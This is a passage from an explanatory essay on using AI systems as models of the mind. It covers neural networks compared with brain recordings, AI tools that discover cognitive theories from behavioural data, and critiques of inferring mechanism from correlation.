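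The team then built a larger, four-layer network and tuned it on a different set of objects. It recognised the test objects about as well as people did. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in the inferior temporal cortex, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model, and the layer below predicted 51.7% in V4. To test whether the match arose merely because the network and the monkey both sort objects into categories, Yamins and colleagues used a hypothetical model given the correct category of every object. It predicted the inferior temporal cortex less well than the network did, and V4 hardly at all.

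The experiment is the strongest early evidence for the approach, because nobody had trained the network's middle layers to resemble V4. But part of the resemblance was built in, since every candidate was a convolutional network, a type with a layout that engineers had based loosely on the visual system. Yamins and colleagues say that neither the layout nor the training was enough on its own to produce the resemblance.

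Transformers owe much less to the brain, so a match between a language model and the brain is more surprising. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. Ten people had read short passages in an fMRI scanner, five had read sentences with electrodes on or in their brains, and another five had listened to stories in a scanner. For each set, the team fitted the regression on 80% of the material and tested it on the rest. They did this five times, holding out a different portion each time.

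The best model overall was GPT-2 XL, a transformer from 2019. It reached nearly 100% of the noise ceiling for the passages and the sentences, but only 32% for the stories. The ceilings were low, which makes these figures less impressive. The highest was a correlation of 0.32, for the passages, so a model that reached it would account for about a tenth of the variance in the recordings. By comparison, the ceiling is 0.82 in some recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex.

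Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Skill at other language tasks, such as judging grammar or whether one sentence follows from another, made no difference. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery* offers a rival account, in which learning to predict words is a good way to discover features of language useful for many purposes. A brain could use those features without predicting anything. GPT-2 XL scored about 51% before any training, so the network's design accounts for part of its success.

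Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, found that a model still predicts brain responses after a developmentally realistic amount of training. This addresses the objection that these models are trained on far more text than any child hears.

### Choosing sentences to control the brain

A model that predicts recordings might only be picking up patterns in the sentences that researchers used. A harder test is to have the model choose new sentences and predict how the brain will respond to them. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) first scanned five people as they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They fitted an encoding model from GPT-2 XL to the average response of the language network, a set of regions, mostly on the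 left of the brain, that respond to language. Its correlation on held-out sentences was 0.38, against a ceiling of 0.56, for a brain score of 68%.

They then used the model to rank about 1.8 million sentences from books, websites and other sources by how strongly the language network should respond to them. They chose 250 predicted to produce the strongest responses, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and 250 predicted to produce the weakest, such as "We were sitting on the couch". Three new volunteers read these mixed in with the original sentences. The language network's response was 85.7% higher for the first group than for the original sentences, and 97.5% lower for the second. When four more people read the sentences in blocks of one kind, the differences were in the same direction but smaller, at 12.9% and 56.6%.

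This is good evidence that the model had learned something general about people, since both the readers and the sentences were new. The experiment also found, independently of the model, that people's language regions responded more strongly to sentences that were improbable, ungrammatical or implausible. But a much simpler model might have chosen many of the same extremes, since improbability alone correlated with the brain's response at 0.30 for the original sentences.

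### Networks trained on brains

Yamins, DiCarlo and Schrimpf trained their networks on tasks, partly because there weren't enough brain recordings to train on. That is changing, and in 2025 Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a model of the mouse visual cortex trained on such recordings. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes how the team recorded neural activity in mice watching hours of action films, including *Mad Max*, and trained a network to predict it. They called it a *foundation model*, the term for a large network trained on broad data and then applied to many tasks. It could predict responses to kinds of images that were not in its training data, and it worked for new mice after a little further fitting.

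Meta has since released a human counterpart, which predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text. According to Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), the model was trained on data from more than 700 volunteers, compared with four for the previous version, and can make predictions for people, languages and tasks that were not in its training data. Meta reports that it consistently beats standard methods, but the announcement gives no scores. The company wants neuroscientists to test hypotheses on the model before they scan anyone. This could save a great deal of time, although they would still have to check any surprising result in people, because it might only be an error in the model.

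Training networks on brain data gives up part of what made goal-driven modelling attractive. Yamins told Weiler that it takes the field "from a theoretical science to an empirical science". If a network trained to recognise objects resembles the visual cortex, the task may explain the resemblance. Training a network to match the cortex directly leaves unexplained why the cortex is the way it is.

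Brain-trained networks also cast doubt on some conclusions from the older method. Early layers of a task-trained network usually match early visual areas, and later layers match later ones, which suggests that the brain needs this hierarchy. *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2023) trained networks directly on fMRI recordings from areas V1 to V4. One network, with a separate branch for each area, predicted the recordings accurately without learning a hierarchy, so accurate prediction does not require one. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, networks trained only on fMRI recordings predicted activity in several later visual areas about as well as the leading task-trained models.

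The fruit fly allows a stricter comparison, because researchers have mapped much of its brain's wiring. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues built a network of 64 types of neuron from the fly's visual system, connected as they are in the fly. The map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how quickly each cell responds. The team set these values by training the network to detect motion in videos, and the trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Every unit stands for an identified cell, so the team could compare units with cells directly, without a regression. Unlike Jonas and Kording with their microprocessor, the fly researchers started with a task as well as the wiring.

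### The few-solutions argument

*Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) argues that a network can resemble a brain without being trained on brain data, because hard tasks have few solutions. The proposal to build intelligence from a theory relies on the same reply to multiple realisability.

According to Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, and those solutions are more alike. To tell whether a photograph is mostly light or mostly dark, a network could average all the pixels, sample a few hundred, or look only at the corners and usually be right. Nearly all such shortcuts fail when the task is to recognise a chair from any angle, in any light and in any room. If a task has many unrelated solutions, the one in the brain is mostly an accident of history, but if only one kind of solution exists, evolution and training must both arrive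 at it, and the task explains why the brain has the features it does.

The principle depends on a fixed class of possible designs. Chess is hard, yet Deep Blue and human grandmasters reached a similar standard by very different methods. A defender of the principle can reply that a machine restricted to human speed would have had to play in a more human way. That seems right, but it means that a hard task is not enough to make a network work like the brain. The network must also work under limits similar to the brain's, and researchers don't know in advance which limits matter.

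*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) formulates the principle mathematically. It distinguishes weak alignment, in which a linear mapping turns one network's activity into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual units match one to one. Brain scores test something like weak alignment, so critics can object that they don't show whether a model's units match individual neurons.

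The theorems show that weak alignment implies strong alignment under certain conditions. Suppose network A has two units that compute *x* and *y*, while network B has two that compute *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. A linear mapping converts either pair into the other, so the networks are weakly aligned. Now suppose each unit outputs its value if it is positive and zero otherwise, as units in many real networks do. When *x* is 1 and *y* is −1, A outputs 1 and 0, while B outputs 0 and 2. When both are 1, A outputs 1 and 1, while B outputs 2 and 0. No linear mapping converts A's outputs into B's across all inputs. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after this step, their units must have matched before it.

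The number of units that must match depends on how difficult the task is. Yamins and Nayebi measure difficulty by *m*, the smallest number of units in a layer that must do this kind of work for any network of that design to succeed. If network A has *d* units in the layer, a fraction of at least *m*/*d* have a partner in network B. With 1,000 units and a task that needs 800, at least 80% match. Further theorems extend alignment backwards from the last layer, so two networks with equivalent final outputs also match in their earlier layers.

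Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is "probably mathematically inevitable". The theorems support this for small, efficient networks with similar layers and simple units, but they don't establish that the visual cortex is such a network. Engineers also tend to train networks with many more units than the task needs, and *m*/*d* can be small for these networks.

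### Whether networks converge on one another

Convergence is easier to test between artificial networks than between networks and brains. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks get better they come to represent the world in the same way, regardless of their design or whether they learn from images or text. One of their explanations extends the few-solutions argument, since the more tasks a network must do, the fewer solutions will work for all of them.

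Researchers compared vision models with language models using about a thousand pictures with captions. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item, they listed the ten others that each model represented as most similar to it, and counted how many were on both lists. For example, if the two models agree and the picture of a harbour is close to pictures of boats and beaches, its caption should be close to captions about boats and beaches. The better the language model was at predicting text, the more its lists agreed with those of the vision models.

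The agreement was far from complete, with the highest scores around 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Chance would give about 0.01, so the two kinds of model share something, but most of the neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues said they didn't know whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Critics have questioned how similarity between networks is measured. In a set of a thousand varied pictures, a dog's nearest neighbours may just be other animals. In a set of millions, they would be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, and networks that agreed on the smaller set might no longer agree. Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks, even when the networks have no more in common. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared,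 though agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Networks may also be alike because engineers copy one another's designs and train on much the same internet data, rather than because of the tasks or the world.

Agreement between networks also makes it harder to use them to choose between theories of the brain. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, a study from Kriegeskorte's laboratory, networks with different designs predicted activity in human visual areas equally well after training and fitting. This is what we would expect if networks converge, but it meant the researchers could not use the recordings to tell which design is most like the brain. They concluded that what the networks shared mattered more than how they differed.

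One response is to use more tests. In the 2025 talk *Using AI to explain the brain*, Schrimpf presents Brain-Score, which compares models on more than 100 sets of brain recordings and behavioural results. A model must do well on many of them to rank highly. Schrimpf reports that the best predictor of a vision model's score has been how well it performs its task, but doubts that building bigger models will be enough to produce a good model of the brain. Increasing size has so far worked better for language models, as the title of *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* indicates.

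### Many tasks instead of one

Most psychologists instead build a small model of a single experiment. Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, argues in *What cognitive science can learn from AI* that such models can mislead, because the best solution to one narrow task may differ from the solution a mind reaches when it has to handle thousands of tasks. The few-solutions argument also implies that many different mechanisms will fit the data from a simple laboratory task.

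Lampinen's evidence comes from experiments in which researchers varied what a network learned from. In one, transformers had to work out the rule behind a series of numerical examples. Those trained on only a few rules behaved as if they had memorised them. Once the variety of rules passed a certain point, the networks switched to a general method that also worked for new rules. In another experiment, an agent that learned simple instructions in a simulated three-dimensional world understood new combinations of words better than agents taught the same language from still images. A psychologist who studied only the narrowly trained networks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the design could do.

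Lampinen also warns against "setting your own homework". A researcher who believes that people reason by formal logic will tend to design a logic puzzle, build a logical program to solve it, and find that it does well. The program's success doesn't show how people decide when to use logic, or whether they use it at all outside the puzzle. Lampinen and Wilka Carvalho therefore recommend that researchers design tests separately from models. They want researchers to keep using simple models, which are easier to understand, but to tie each one to a large model that can do the full range of tasks.

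A critic who replied beneath the essay pointed out that the volunteers in a simple experiment have had a lifetime of rich experience. The experiment tests whatever solution their brains reached, so a network that behaves differently has found a different solution. This is a good defence of simple experiments, but not of models trained only on the experiment. A network may need broad training to resemble a human mind, and it would still have to behave like one in artificial conditions. For example, people often fail to notice large changes in a scene, and a good model of human vision should miss them too.

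## The case for AI as a tool that finds theories of the mind

An AI system can help explain the mind without resembling one. Researchers can use it to search through more theories than anyone could write by hand, then read the best ones and test them on people. This depends on a good way to check the theories it finds.

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Its predictions can be checked very well because other laboratories measure protein shapes directly. In a blind contest in 2020, the organisers kept newly measured shapes secret until the predictions were in. CSET's *Machine Intelligence for Scientific Discovery and Engineering Invention* describes such methods as accurate to within the width of an atom. A biologist can use AlphaFold without believing that it folds a protein as nature does.

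Mathematics has a stricter check, since people can be sure that a computer-verified proof is correct without reading it. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

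A theory of the mind that nobody could understand would be of little use, even if it predicted behaviour well. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) say that the goal of basic science is "not prediction or control, but understanding". Researchers also have no measured structure of a thought to compare with a theory, and no program that can certify that a theory is correct. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason psychology has been hard to automate.

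Researchers have to combine several weaker checks. They test a theory on people whose choices weren't used in the search. They also run the search on simulated people whose strategy they already know, much as Jonas and Kording recommended trying neuroscience's methods on a machine that engineers understand. The most demanding check is to derive a surprising prediction from the theory and test it in a new experiment.

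### Theories of risky choice from thousands of gambles

Suppose someone can have 45 dollars for certain or toss a coin for 100. The coin toss has an expected value of 50 dollars, but many people would take the 45. Expected utility theory explains this by assuming that people weigh the subjective worth, or utility, of each payout:

*V* = *u*(*x*₁)*p*₁ + *u*(*x*₂)*p*₂ + …

The *x*'s are the payouts, the *p*'s are their probabilities, and *u* turns money into utility. If *u* is the square root, the coin toss has a utility of 5 and the certain 45 dollars has a utility of about 6.7. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people can also distort the probabilities. Theorists had to propose the shape of *u* themselves, and they usually chose a simple curve.

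Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used a neural network to learn the curve that converts payouts into utilities, and kept the rest of the equation the same. They adjusted the network's weights until the whole equation predicted people's choices as well as possible. Because the network computed only utility, the researchers could plot its output and read it like any other curve. They repeated this for a hierarchy of theories, each allowing something that a simpler one forbids, such as distorted probabilities. The gain in accuracy at each step shows how much the extra freedom matters.

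The method needs a great deal of data because human choices are noisy. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues had already assembled more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 problems for *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), and the 2021 analysis used a collection of similar scope. Oh and Gobet write in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) that the networks captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. The networks also recovered the S-shaped utility curve of prospect theory without being given it. The main new finding was that the value people place on a payout depends on the other gambles on offer. Peterson's final model therefore mixes two utility curves and two ways of weighting probabilities, in proportions that vary with the problem. A network sets those proportions, which makes this part of the theory harder to interpret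 than the curves.

People had drawn up the hierarchy and the networks fitted the curves, so a commentary in *Science*, quoted by the NOMIS Foundation, exaggerated when it concluded that theory generation "can be outsourced to powerful machine-learning algorithms". *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) later gave the search more freedom by using symbolic regression, which assembles formulas from basic operations and keeps those that best balance accuracy against length. The search rediscovered both expected utility and prospect theory from the same gambles. Its short formula for prospect theory was about as accurate as the version with neural networks in it, predicting people's preferences with 82.4% accuracy against 82.33%.

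Even a large dataset can mislead. TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* describes a study that compared people's choices between these gambles with laboratory data. In the large dataset, choices were unusually close to fifty-fifty even when one gamble was plainly better. A network trained on a laboratory study predicted the large dataset better than any other model that hadn't been trained on it, once the researchers added random error to the network's choices. Networks trained on such data may therefore learn, in part, how carelessly people answer.

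A network can also help by showing where an existing theory fails, even if it supplies no part of the theory itself. Oh and Gobet describe a network trained on 82.8 million moves by players of four-in-a-row. Its accuracy served as a noise ceiling, and its correct predictions helped identify moves that a readable model of the players' planning got wrong. Other researchers have used Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, to improve a readable model in the same way.

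### Strategies read from very small networks

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) made the whole network small enough to understand, often with just one to four units. A recurrent network carries some activity forward from one step to the next, which gives it a memory. The researchers trained each network to predict the choices of one animal or person from that individual's earlier choices and rewards.

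In one task, two monkeys chose between two options in a total of 15,500 trials. One option gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and at some point these odds swapped without warning. In this task and two others with rats and mice, the tiny networks outperformed more than 30 existing cognitive models at predicting choices, and did about as well as larger networks.

To find a monkey's strategy, the researchers plotted how strongly the network favoured one option before each trial against how much that preference then changed, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and reward. If the network has a single unit, these curves describe everything it does. Standard theories produce recognisable shapes. For example, a monkey that understood the task perfectly would treat a failure on one option as evidence for the other, so its curves for a failure on one option and a reward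 on the other would coincide. The real monkey's curves for these two events differed.

In a network with two units, the value of the chosen option drifted towards the value of the other option after an unrewarded choice. Existing models had it drift towards zero. Suppose the chosen option has a value of 0.4, the other has 0.8, and the drift covers a quarter of the distance. The old rule lowers the chosen option to 0.3, while the new one raises it to 0.5, even though the choice went unrewarded. When Ji-An and colleagues added the new rule to an ordinary learning model, it predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network, so they could use an equation in the network's place.

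The method is harder to use on people. A network needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from each subject before it beat the older models, and people in these experiments usually complete 150 to 200. The researchers therefore trained one large network on everybody and used its predictions to train a small network for each person. The best networks for people had 5 to 20 units, which is too many to plot in this way, so Ji-An and colleagues had to summarise them with regressions, which give a simpler picture of how each preference changes.

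### Programs that a language model evolves

Another approach, older than language models, is to search directly for a program that a person can read. *Heuristic search of heuristics* describes a system that begins with random programs, modifies them, and favours those whose choices and reaction times are closest to people's. A language model improves such a search because it was trained on a great deal of code and psychology, so its changes are more likely to make sense.

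Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used FunSearch, a Google DeepMind tool of this kind. Their data came from humans, rats and fruit flies choosing repeatedly between options whose rewards varied. Each candidate program used the last choice, the last reward and whatever it had stored in memory to assign a probability to each possible next choice. Ordinary software fitted the program's parameters to each subject and scored its predictions on other sessions. The language model then wrote new programs based on the high-scoring ones. For all three species, the search found programs that predicted behaviour better than the best existing cognitive model.

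The programs that predicted well were not always easy to understand. Kasenberg and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, extended the search to five datasets and measured complexity with a formula that counts a program's variables and operations. The best programs predicted as well as large neural networks, but they were on average about 13 times as complex as the handmade models, and the researchers found them long and repetitive. The researchers then searched for shorter programs that kept at least a set share of the improvement in prediction. When they required half of the improvement, they found programs that were simpler than the handmade models and that they could readily understand, but when they required 90%, they often could not understand the results.

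One of the simpler findings concerns people who chose among four keys, each worth between 1 and 100 points. In the standard theory, a key's value moves part of the way towards each reward it gives. Suppose a key starts at 50 and moves halfway each time. Rewards of 80 and then 40 take it to 65 and then 52.5. If the first reward had been 20, the key would have ended at 37.5. A high reward two trials ago therefore makes the key more attractive.

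In the discovered program, each new reward replaces the old value of the key, so the key ends at 40 in both cases. Meanwhile, the values of the other keys drift towards the average of recent rewards, which is higher if the first reward was 80. So the program predicts that a high reward two trials ago makes people more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the human choices and found it. The data weren't new, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about a new experiment, but the standard theory had predicted the opposite.

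The researchers discovered the replacement rule only when they removed parts of the program and checked which ones affected its predictions. When they had only read the code, the program appeared to move the value gradually, as in the standard theory.

### An equation for choosing between two options

*Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) introduced a quicker method called GeCCo. The researchers gave a language model a description of an experiment, some participants' choices and a simple example of the kind of program they wanted. The model wrote three candidate theories as Python code. Ordinary software fitted these to other participants' choices and returned the best one to the model, which then wrote three more. After ten rounds, the researchers compared the best theory with the best published model on a third group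 of participants. The search took at most eight hours for each type of task.

In one experiment, people chose between two options described by four features, each present or absent. Every feature had a stated validity, which is how reliably it indicates the better option. The validities were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Psychologists had three well-known theories of how people make such choices. In "take the best", a person goes by the most valid feature on which the options differ and ignores the rest. In equal weighting, they pick the option with more features. In the weighted additive strategy, they pick the option whose features have the higher total validity.

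The best program, which Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote, calculates the value of an option as:

*V* = 0.9*x*₁ + 0.8*dx*₂ + 0.7*d*²*x*₃ + 0.6*d*³*x*₄

Each *x* is 1 if the option has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The discount *d* differs from person to person, and the software estimates it from that person's choices. A second equation turns the values into the probability of choosing option A:

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(*t*(*V*_B − *V*_A)))

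Here *t* measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value.

Suppose A has only the first feature and B has the other three. A is worth 0.9 whatever the discount. For a person with a discount of 1, B is worth 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1, so they prefer B, which matches the weighted additive strategy. For someone with a discount of 0.5, B is worth 0.4 + 0.175 + 0.075 = 0.65, so they prefer A, which matches the take-the-best strategy. If *t* is 4, this person chooses A about 73% of the time. The preference switches from A to B as the discount rises past about 0.62.

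The two strategies are thus points on a single scale, set by one number. Rmus and colleagues say that the scale also includes equal weighting. With these validities, equal weighting requires a "discount" of about 1.14, which gives each feature a weight of about 0.9. At that value the number is no longer a discount, so a reader who relied on the language model's name for it would misunderstand the theory.

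To compare theories, the researchers used the Bayesian information criterion, on which lower is better:

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

In this formula, *k* is the number of parameters, *n* is the number of choices and *L* is the probability the theory gave to the choices people made. The new equation scored 39.4 on average, and the best published model scored 52.0. But the published model estimates a separate weight for each feature, so it has three more parameters. Even if each person had made only one choice for each of the 24 pairs of options in the study, those parameters would have added about 9.5 points (3 × ln 24) to its score. Most of the equation's 12.6-point advantage therefore comes from having fewer parameters. That is a merit in a theory, but it doesn't mean the equation predicts people's choices much better.

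GeCCo also matched or beat the published models in experiments on learning, planning and memory, though its advantage in planning was too small to be statistically reliable. When Rmus and colleagues gave it data on choices made by simulated people, it found programs close to the ones that had produced the data.

### Agents that run the experiments

All these searches began with data that people had already collected. A complete instrument would also choose the next experiment, which is easier if it can predict how experiments will turn out. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested language models on such predictions. They took summaries of recent neuroscience studies and made a second version of each with the result changed. Language models picked the real version 81% of the time on average, compared with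 63% for human experts. Each model picked the version it rated more probable as text. This is useful for planning, but a probability doesn't explain why an experiment came out as it did. The models in that study are also now several generations old.

By June 2026, AutoCog, a system built by Jagadish and colleagues, could run the whole cycle. Its agents, which are based on a language model, start from two rival theories and design an experiment for which the theories predict different results. The system recruits volunteers online, compares their choices with both theories' predictions and has an agent rewrite the weaker theory. The researchers decide in advance what kind of task to use and what form a theory can take. In each of its two main runs, AutoCog went through five cycles, with ten experiments on a total of 250 people.

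The volunteers chose between products rated by several experts, some more reliable than others. In the second run, the ratings were whole numbers, and AutoCog produced a theory in which each extra point counts for less as the rating rises. The researchers then published their predictions and ran a new study. One question offered products rated 1, 4, 2, 2 and 0, 5, 2, 2. Each is one point ahead on one rating, but the first product's advantage is at the low end of the scale. If all points counted equally, people would have no reason to favour either type of product, but they chose the type with the low-end advantage 58% of the time, reliably above half.

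The evidence was weaker for another prediction, that a given difference between products matters less when all the ratings are higher. The share of people choosing the expected option fell only from 77.4% to 74.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for that drop included zero. The discovery is also only partly new, since prospect theory has long held that people become less sensitive to money as the amounts grow. AutoCog extended this idea to experts' ratings, and the new study supports the extension.

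### Limits of the search

Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues acknowledge in *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) that "no search procedure can discover what the representation forbids". Peterson's networks could change the shape of a curve but couldn't produce a theory in which people ignore the probabilities and ask a friend. AutoCog can vary the ratings in a product choice but can't switch to a different task that might reveal more.

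Python can express any procedure a computer can run, so in programs like GeCCo the practical limit is what the language model tends to write. AutoCog's tests on simulated people give some idea of how strong that tendency is. Within five cycles, it recovered familiar strategies and some odd ones, such as alternating between the options. But it did badly on simulated people who went against the majority of the ratings, and needed up to 20 cycles to find theories that behaved like them. Enough data can overcome the model's tendencies, but an experimenter studying real people wouldn't know when to stop.

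A more serious worry is that a short program can fit the data without being the process people use. For example, AutoCog's first run, which used ratings of only 0 or 1, produced a theory in which people raise each validity to a power, whereas GeCCo's equation multiplies it by a discount that depends on its place in the order. With a power of 5, the four validities from the earlier experiment get relative weights of 1, 0.55, 0.28 and 0.13. With a discount of 0.6, GeCCo's equation gives 1, 0.53, 0.28 and 0.14. It would be hard to distinguish the theories using the choices in that experiment, even though people exaggerate differences in reliability in the first theory and lose interest as they go down a list in the second. If all the features were equally reliable, people would treat them alike under the first theory but still favour the one at the top under the second.

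Cao and Yamins argue that hard tasks have few solutions, and most of these experiments use easy tasks, so the problem looks general. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) evolved programs to predict how people and language models play a game. Because of this problem, it treats the programs as hypotheses about mechanism that still need testing. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) rejects programs that fail tests of their logic and removes redundant parameters during the search, but these checks can't choose between two good programs.

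Brain recordings can sometimes test a discovered theory. In one of Kasenberg and colleagues' datasets, monkeys chose among three pictures, and occasionally a new picture replaced an old one. The standard model adds a bonus for a new picture to the same variable that tracks reward, so the effects of novelty and reward have to fade at the same rate. It underestimates how often monkeys try the new picture at first. Most of the discovered programs track novelty in a separate variable that fades at its own rate. If the monkeys' brains do the same, neuroscientists should be able to find activity that tracks novelty but not reward, and disrupting it should make the monkeys less curious without making them worse at learning which picture brings reward.

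## The case against treating AI systems as models of minds

Some critics object to particular systems. They have used experiments to challenge the networks that serve as models of vision and disputed what Centaur's predictions explain, and Noam Chomsky rejects language models as an account of human language. Others think that treating any AI system as a model of the mind rests on bad reasoning. Much of this general case comes from Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and their colleagues. They accept treating thinking as a kind of computation, but they object to what researchers conclude when a machine acts like a person or its activity correlates with a brain's.

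### Reasoning backwards from a correlation

*On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) finds a logical mistake called "affirming the consequent" in research that compares networks with brains. A doctor would make the same mistake by concluding that a patient has measles because measles usually causes a rash and the patient has one. It's reasonable to believe that if a network works as the brain does, its activity will correlate with brain recordings. But when researchers find that correlation, they conclude that the network does work as the brain does, or write in a way that invites readers to conclude it.

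Guest and Martin built their version of the argument from phrases in published papers. They don't think anyone would defend it in so bare a form, and they point out that researchers don't apply it consistently. If a good correlation guaranteed that a network sees as people do, then a network that mistakes a panda for a gibbon after imperceptible changes to the pixels could never have correlated well with people. Nobody draws that conclusion. Researchers, including Doerig and colleagues, say instead that the network needs different training or an extra mechanism. They therefore count a success as evidence that the network is like a brain, but treat a failure only as a reason to improve the network.

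The usual reply is that scientists reason from effects to causes all the time. A doctor who sees a rash looks inside the patient's cheeks for small white spots, because almost nothing but measles causes them. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. It never gives certainty, but it gets stronger as the evidence rules out other explanations.

A rough calculation shows how much the strength of the evidence from a good prediction depends on how often networks with the wrong mechanism would also predict well. Suppose a neuroscientist thinks there is a 10% chance that a network shares a certain mechanism with the visual cortex. If it does, it has a 90% chance of predicting the recordings well. If it doesn't, it still has a 50% chance, because many features of an image are useful for predicting the brain's response. After a good prediction, the probability of a shared mechanism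 rises to only 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.45), or about 17%. If only 5% of networks with the wrong mechanism would pass the test, the probability rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 67%.

A brain score means little until someone has estimated how often the wrong kind of network would score as well. Yamins and colleagues excluded one rival explanation by showing that knowing every object's category was not enough to predict the monkeys' neurons. But in Kriegeskorte's laboratory, several different network designs predicted the recordings equally well, so the results did not single out one design.

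Guest and Martin anticipate this reply, and even recommend that researchers recast their arguments as inferences to the best explanation. But they doubt that the field has any good explanations yet, and the best of several bad ones can still be wrong. Their doubt applies to the 5% in the calculation, because nobody knows how often a mechanism that nobody has thought of would pass. It would be a poor reason to stop comparing networks with brains, though, since one way to find new rival mechanisms is to build them.

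### Two ways to sort cards

Rival explanations are hard to exclude because of multiple realisability, which means that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Guest and Martin imagine two clocks with the same face, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Someone who studied the first to learn about the second might wrongly conclude that the second also needs winding.

They borrow a test for such analogies from the philosopher John Norton. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of an element can generalise to every other sample, because an element is the same stuff everywhere. The same inference fails for wax, because different waxes are different mixtures. An analogy between a network and a brain needs a similar fact. Cao and Yamins try to supply one with their claim that hard tasks have few solutions.

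Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, illustrate multiple realisability with two sorting procedures. Someone putting a row of five numbered cards in order could use either one. In bubble sort, they go along the row from left to right, compare each card with the next, and swap the two if they are the wrong way round. They repeat this until they get through the whole row without a swap. In insertion sort, they take each card in turn, starting with the second, compare it with the cards on its left until they find where it belongs, and slot it in. Both procedures always produce the same final order, so no list of starting and final orders could show which one a person uses.

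Timing could show whether a person is sorting cards by bubble sort or insertion sort. If the cards start as 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, bubble sort carries the 5 to the end in one pass and needs a second pass to check, which makes 8 comparisons. Insertion sort takes 7. If the cards start as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, bubble sort moves the 1 only one place to the left in each pass, so it needs five passes and 20 comparisons. Insertion sort still takes 7. A person who is much slower on the second row is probably not using insertion sort, provided that each comparison takes them about the same time.

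An experimenter could also interrupt the sorting partway through. After two passes of bubble sort, the second row reads 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. Insertion sort leaves the 1 at the far end until its last step, then moves it straight to the front. The experimenter could also secretly switch the 2 and the 3 just before that last step. Insertion sort never rechecks cards it has already sorted, so it finishes with 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Bubble sort would correct a similar switch between passes.

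Psychologists can measure times and errors in much the same way, and neuroscientists can sometimes observe or disrupt the steps in between. Multiple realisability is therefore a good reason to test more than whether outputs match, but it doesn't show that a machine can never be a model of a mind.

The level of detail used to describe the steps also matters. Guest and Martin mention that a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need and carries them out early, so the steps it takes can differ from the ones in the program. Two computers might both run insertion sort while their processors carry out different steps. A researcher who claims that people sort by insertion needs only the order of people's comparisons and moves to match the algorithm's.

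Still, there is always another procedure that would pass every test so far. Van Rooij and colleagues count one possible theory for each combination of an algorithm and a physical system that could run it. They accept that the theories they prefer, which describe the problem the mind solves, have the same difficulty and remain conjectures. The difficulty applies to every theory of the mind, including those psychologists write by hand.

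### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

More ambitiously, Van Rooij and colleagues also say they have proved that nobody can build a humanlike mind by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. If so, every AI system that researchers now use as a model of the mind must be a bad model, which they call a "decoy".

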